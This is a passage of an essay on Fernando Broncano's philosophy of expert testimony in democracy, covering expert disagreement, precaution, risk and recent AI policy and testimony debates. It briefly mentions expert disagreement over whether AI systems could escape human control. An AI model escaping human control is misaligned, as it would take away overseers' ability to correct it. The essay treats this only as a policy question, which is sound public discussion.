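When experts speak as experts, listeners take their words as established fact. Experts must therefore signal when they leave that role, which they do when they speak as ordinary citizens, go beyond their competence or start arguing to win a controversy. Broncano compares this to teaching. Good teachers tell their students when they are giving a political opinion, and those who present such an opinion as part of the subject abuse the students' trust. He considers this abuse a form of corruption because it turns authority back into arbitrary power.

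This duty goes further than the familiar rule, which Broncano attributes to Jürgen Habermas, that experts should stay within their own field. An engineer may talk about justice, provided she makes clear that her expertise gives her no special authority on it. The duty is hardest to observe when a single sentence combines a technical finding with a value judgment. "The dam is safe" sounds purely technical, but it usually means that the dam is safe enough, and how much risk is acceptable is for the people living below it to decide.

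The assembly also has to know who the experts are. Broncano says the assembly has a right and a duty to set up filters. The usual filter is judgement by peers, especially when reviewers do not know whose work they are reading. He cites a model by the philosopher Jesús Zamora Bonilla in which experts, out of self-interest, choose the rules that best promote a given quality of knowledge. He finds the model plausible but cannot see how agreement among experts would lead the assembly to recognise them.

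Broncano takes his own answer from Athens, which elected its generals and then deferred to them. He thinks it would be madness to elect scientists in the same way. Citizens choose scientists indirectly, by maintaining a public research system that trains and selects them, so citizens have a strong interest in making that system reliable. But they can judge its reliability only with the help of people it has trained. And a referee who approves an article on concrete has not checked whether its author gives good advice about dams. The system's training and selection make it more reasonable to defer to scientists, but citizens still need a way to notice when the whole system has gone wrong.

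### Opinion, interests and the political causes of dependence

The Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis gave experts a much smaller role. In Broncano's summary, he argued that people consult a doctor about their health but not about their children's careers, so experts matter but have only a marginal place in life. He thought that politics deals in opinion rather than knowledge, and that believing in a single correct policy makes it possible for a group to claim to have discovered it.

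Broncano concedes much of this. He writes that democracy will always rest on opinion, and that an assembly has the right to be radically wrong as long as it sees clearly which risks it is taking responsibility for. The experts' role is only to help it see those risks. He still classes Castoriadis with Feyerabend as someone who would vote on everything, but the example of the doctor does not support this, since a patient can run her own life without voting on the result of her blood test. Broncano and Castoriadis are closer than Broncano suggests, and both have reason to worry when an expert report presents a choice as a necessity.

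Constructivists in the sociology of science also object that experts have interests like everyone else, so scientific controversies do not differ in kind from political ones. Broncano distinguishes this view from a sociologist's finding that an industry has captured a particular committee. Better rules might fix that problem, whereas constructivists believe that interests have always influenced experts and always will. He replies that constructivism undermines the practice of testimony on which any division of intellectual labour depends. This reply identifies a harm that would follow if the constructivists were right, but does not show that they are wrong.

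Broncano's other reply is stronger. Zapata Clavería (2022) draws on the sociologist Michel Callon's idea of "hybrid forums", which bring experts and laypeople together, to criticise how institutions draw a boundary between them. Broncano agrees that nobody can draw this boundary in advance by looking at who has interests, but he says that a democracy can draw it politically, by deciding who takes on an expert's duties. An expert can then have interests and still be answerable for what she says.

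Both replies assume that citizens depend on experts. Almendros (2016), in *Tecnociencia y democracia*, argues that this dependence has largely political causes, because citizens have little say in the aims of research and limited access to its results. She holds that experts share in political authority just as every other citizen does. She also notes that uncertainty can increase experts' power, because advising becomes closer to deciding when nobody knows what will happen. Wider access to knowledge would help, but even a well-informed public would not have time to check every calculation.

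Broncano has since moved some way towards this view. Broncano (2026), in *Conocimiento, democracia y riesgo epistémico*, lists overvaluing experts among the epistemic wrongs that political philosophers have documented, and says that institutions, including scientific ones, strategically produce much public ignorance. He still thinks it hypocritical to demand that every citizen become an expert. But he now stresses that people who delegate authority keep some responsibility for what others do in their name, so they have to do more than choose an adviser and listen.

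### When the experts disagree

Broncano's solution works best when the experts agree. His table, whose heading describes the three people in it as experts, shows what happens when they disagree. In List's version, the experts advise on global warming. The first premise is that emissions are above a threshold, and the second is that emissions above it will cause significant warming. A majority of the panel accepts each premise, but a majority also denies that there will be significant warming.

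An assembly that defers to this panel does not know which assertion to accept, because the three experts contradict one another. Each has given their word honestly and is answerable for it, but the panel as a body has promised nothing. The filters do not help the assembly choose, since all three experts have passed them.

Broncano says working out a compromise between his three conditions is beyond the paper's scope. His remark that experts matter most for the premises suggests that the assembly should take the majority view on each premise and draw the conclusion itself. For a rough calculation, suppose each expert has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each premise and their errors are independent, which is optimistic for people with similar training. If both premises are true, voting on premises detects the danger about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for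 voting on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, so that there is no danger of this kind, voting on premises raises a false alarm about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for voting on the conclusion.

The choice of procedure therefore depends partly on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and climate experts have no special authority over that question. The assembly has to decide it, preferably before hearing the panel, because afterwards everyone will know which procedure gives the result they want. If the assembly goes by the premises and gets a "yes", it will act on a conclusion that only one of its three experts asserted. A and C are responsible for the first premise and A and B for the second, but the assembly is responsible for the inference it drew from them.

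## Public decisions about risky technologies, including AI

An assembly whose experts disagree can also delay its decision until they agree. Some critics of science recommend waiting as the cautious response to a technology that may be dangerous. Broncano answers these critics in the last pages of *Dar la palabra*.

### Waiting for the experts

He attributes the argument for waiting to the constructivists. It has five steps:

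1. Controversy is a normal part of science.
2. Each side in a public controversy recruits the best support it can find, including scientists.
3. The experts therefore divide over the issue, and so over what to do.
4. The decision may have very serious consequences for society.
5. While the controversy is open, society should apply the precautionary principle and take no measure.

The constructivist adds that controversies rarely end in consensus. More often, people forget the problem or something outside science closes the debate. This claim damages the argument, because if experts seldom reach agreement, a society that waits for them to agree may wait forever.

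Broncano recognises here the ancient sceptical argument from diversity, that one should suspend judgement because opinions differ. He accepts it under certain conditions but denies that it settles what to do, since people always act under uncertainty. Even when they doubt the premises, they must decide at some point on the best reasons available, including an estimate of the consequences and an open statement of the values involved. The consequences of doing nothing, the "zero option", also count. For example, a country that replaces a nuclear power station with coal avoids one risk but exposes its people to more soot.

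The argument Broncano attacks is cruder than most versions of the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Under that principle, governments should act before the experts agree, whereas the constructivist Broncano describes would have them wait. His reply applies equally to a manufacturer who opposes regulation until the science is settled. Tobacco companies argued this way for decades and paid for some of the research that kept the question open. If disagreement were enough to block a measure, anyone who could fund a dissenting study could block it.

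It is harder to say how an assembly should weigh its options. Broncano distrusts technological forecasts, so he cannot expect a reliable figure for each one. A defender of precaution can add that some mistakes are irreversible, and that waiting is very valuable when it keeps both options open. Broncano's reply is compatible with this argument, but he does not say how much weight irreversibility should have.

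Broncano therefore still finds precaution "perfectly acceptable" as a proposal for action, provided its advocates answer for it like everyone else. They have to choose whether to speak as experts or as citizens who form a pressure group. An ecologist who testifies that a pesticide kills bees is answerable for that finding, while a neighbour who thinks the village should not run the risk needs only a reason she can defend in public.

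### Citizens who become experts

Following the sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, Broncano observes that some laypeople affected by a controversy become experts, as when patients with a little-studied disease start investigating it. In a well-known case from the late 1980s, some AIDS activists in the United States taught themselves virology and the design of clinical trials because they had such a strong interest in the outcome. They persuaded researchers to change the rules for entering trials and to let activists sit on the committees that planned them.

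Broncano has no objection, since he allows every interest into the debate. But anyone who speaks as an expert must declare her interests publicly and meet an expert's obligations when reporting her findings. This applies both to a patient who has read the journals and to a professor with a grant from a drug company.

Declaring an interest may achieve less than Broncano hopes. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions, and some earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were worse than without disclosure. An assembly that learns of an adviser's interest therefore also needs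 a way to check the advice, such as a second adviser with a different interest.

### Risk, danger and what is at stake

Twenty years later, in *Conocimiento, democracia y riesgo epistémico*, Broncano gives risk a much larger place in his theory. He adopts the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, a possible loss that people attribute to a decision, and danger, one they attribute to an outside cause. A flood is a danger to a village that can do nothing about it, but if engineers know how to build a dyke and the council votes against it, the flood becomes a risk that the council has taken.

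In Luhmann's account, this way of thinking is modern. People saw catastrophes as part of the order of the cosmos until insurance, loans and mortgages accustomed them to an open future that depended partly on their present decisions. This gives Broncano a better basis for his earlier point about the zero option. Declining to act also makes some futures real and excludes others, so it is a risk too.

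The distinction between risk and danger also helps explain why experts often fail to reassure people. A company that saves money on maintenance at a chemical plant takes a risk, while the family next door, who had no say in the decision, faces a danger. An engineer may correctly tell the family that driving is more likely to kill them, but they can accept this and still object that nobody asked them. Broncano does not develop this point, though it supports his view that technical decisions need public consent.

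Broncano divides risk into three components: the possible harm or gain, people's control over the outcome or at least their ability to estimate it, and the importance of what is at stake. Epistemologists used to neglect the third. In one example, a couple who believe their bank opens on Saturdays consider waiting until then to deposit a cheque, but remember that a very important payment is due and their account is short of money. The same evidence is no longer good enough. In another, William Tell aims at the apple on his son's head and checks everything far more carefully than he would for an ordinary target. Broncano points out that the life at stake is the son's. How much evidence a person needs depends partly on what other people will lose if she is wrong.

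This idea can supply the standard of care missing from his account of testimony. By this standard, an official who tells a town not to worry about an earthquake needs much better grounds than one who promises good weather for a picnic, even if both are sincere. Broncano does not apply the idea to expert advisers himself, but it fits his theory well.

Broncano now presents democracy as a system for jointly monitoring epistemic risks, which are dangers of harm from false or badly formed beliefs. He thinks democracy's value comes from how people hold one another to account for how their actions and beliefs affect others, and he rejects the view that it is valuable only because it produces good decisions. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compared a reliable way of forming beliefs to a coffee machine, whose value is just the value of the coffee. If democracy were like that, citizens would have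 no reason to keep it once something else made better decisions.

Public vigilance depends on conflict. People trust one another easily but also check whether an informant is reliable, and Broncano thinks this habit weakens where everyone hears the same official story. Clashes between people in different social positions, which the philosopher José Medina calls "epistemic friction", can revive it. People who have suffered a harm may recognise it before anyone has a concept for it, as women did when they compared their experiences at work before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Broncano calls this sharing of experience an "epistemic fraternity". He uses "epistemic solidarity" for cases where people who have not suffered the harm start to examine their own blind spots.

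Broncano now says that citizens must also watch for signs that experts are being overvalued, a clear shift of emphasis since *Dar la palabra*. He also says that deliberative democracy, the theory he started from, distorts matters by imagining citizens as "super-deliberators". His earlier and later positions are compatible, because an assembly can accept expert testimony while people outside it look for what the experts have missed. But he does not explain who decides whether an alarm is justified when the citizens keeping watch disagree. An assembly that hears two contradictory alarms is in no better position than one whose expert panel is divided.

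### What Broncano says about AI

In *Las entrañas de la inteligencia artificial y lo entrañable de su uso*, Broncano (2025) discusses generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The title plays on *entrañas* (entrails) and *entrañable*, Quintanilla's word for technologies that people can live with on close terms. Quintanilla's ten criteria are that these technologies should be open, adaptable to other uses, docile, limited in their consequences, reversible, recoverable, comprehensible, participatory, sustainable and socially responsible.

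Broncano goes through the list quickly and mostly answers that it depends. Chatbots are partly docile, because they respond to what the user types, but they also generate something new. They are participatory in that they learn from what millions of people have written, though this may amount to an enormous expropriation. The overall effect on a civilisation that is rebuilding itself around AI is not foreseeable, though single results may be. People could reverse the technology by destroying the data stores and training facilities, but they could not unlearn how to make it, any more than they could unlearn that the earth goes round the sun.

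The test of foreseeable consequences is hard to reconcile with Broncano's own theory of control, which does not require foresight. Under that theory, a society controls AI if it can notice when something it values is deteriorating and can still act in time.

Broncano spends much of the article arguing against the "singularity", the predicted moment when machine intelligence overtakes that of humanity as a whole. He thinks general intelligence requires a body, emotions, an order of values and a life that one can tell as a story, as well as the ability to solve problems in many fields. He describes the systems of the time as dependent on their users' questions and confined to a fairly controlled environment of digital text and images. He wrote part of this in 2023, and the description is out of date. AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision and have solved mathematical problems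 that had been open for generations. These advances don't affect his remarks about bodies and values, but a system may not need a body or a life story to be dangerous.

His political demands have aged better. He expects the internal connections of these systems to stay opaque and their design confidential, but he wants the law to require transparency about how companies train them, whose data they take and which uses leave people less capable. He also calls for democratic control of digital space, which he compares to the decolonisation of physical territory. He concludes that people should fear human powers and not AIs. That conclusion is too quick by the standard of *Dar la palabra*, where Broncano argued that disagreement among experts does not excuse a society from deciding what to do. Experts disagree in this way about whether AI systems could escape human control.

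### Four questions for two AI policies

Broncano mentions the European Union's rules on AI in passing but does not examine any particular law. His argument still suggests four questions to ask about such laws. Has the matter reached public debate? Whose testimony counts as evidence, and what interests have those people declared? Who decides? Does anyone consider the downsides of inaction? Answering these questions for a particular policy applies his argument but does not report his own opinions.

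In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable AI models up to thirty days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI, a competitor, limited the release of another model at the government's request. Although the order called the framework voluntary, the executive could in practice decide whether models were available.

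The framework does badly on public debate because people had to argue about it without being able to examine it. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There may be good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as a method of attacking a power grid, but they don't justify withholding who the testers are, what interests they have or what standard a model must meet. Without such information, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials compared the harm of leaving a model available with the harm of withdrawing it from its users.

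Illinois took a more public route when its legislature passed SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Elected representatives decided openly that the developers' own word was not enough. An auditor comes close to Broncano's expert, since she examines evidence that citizens cannot access and signs her name to the result. If the company she examines pays her and can replace her the next year, she should declare that interest, because it could affect her independence.

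The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. The delay may be sensible, because few people yet know how to audit such systems and hasty audits could give false assurance. But it is still a zero option for a year in which developers will release new models, and its consequences should be considered too.

### Where the argument fits badly

Broncano's filters for experts assume a public research system that trains specialists and lets them judge one another. In AI, the developers employ many of the leading specialists and control access to unreleased models. An outside researcher may understand the technology and still have to take the company's word for what a model did in testing, so she is epistemically dependent too. Declarations of interest help little if most of the people who know a system best would have to declare the same interest. A government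 could pay for its own testers and give them a legal right of access to unreleased models, which would be in the spirit of Broncano's public research system.

There is also no single assembly that represents everyone an AI model affects. Illinois can require a developer to accept an audit, but people in Nairobi or Madrid who use the same model had no vote on what the auditor checks. Luhmann would call the harm they face a danger rather than a risk, because it results from a decision other people made. Broncano explains what each assembly should ask of its experts but says little about what it owes to people outside it.

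Companies have tried to consult the public themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the statements with the broadest support into a set of principles, trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on principles the company had written. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles was less biased on nine social dimensions.

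So ordinary citizens can write workable rules for a complicated technology. But the participants voted on statements without discussing them, and people who vote on principles one at a time can approve a set that conflicts in particular cases, much as in the discursive dilemma. The company also chose the question and decided what to do with the answer, so the exercise belongs to the agora, where opinion forms, and did not give citizens the power to decide.

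### Whether an AI system can give its word

Citizens and officials increasingly ask AI systems instead of experts. For Broncano, an expert's statement is evidence because the expert has given their word for it. A chatbot can produce the same statement without anyone vouching for it.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Assertion*. They hold that a speaker can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can impose sanctions on it. Language models may meet the first condition, because developers can train them to be accurate, but Butlin and Viebahn think the models fail the second. They accept that a person or company can use an AI system to make its own assertions.

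Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, disagrees with theories that reserve testimony for human beings. He proposes a separate category of "AI-testimony" for statements that a system produces without a human directly involved and that people experience much as they would a person's words. This describes well how people use chatbots, and someone who relies on a system with a good record may be reasonable. But Broncano's assembly also needs someone who must explain and put things right if the advice turns out to be careless.

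Sometimes that person is easy to find. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada sets its own refund rules, so it could fairly answer for what its chatbot told customers about them. The developer of a general-purpose system, however, has not vouched for every answer it may give about dams or vaccines. An assembly can still use such an answer as it would use an instrument reading, but the answer counts as testimony only after an engineer has checked and signed it.
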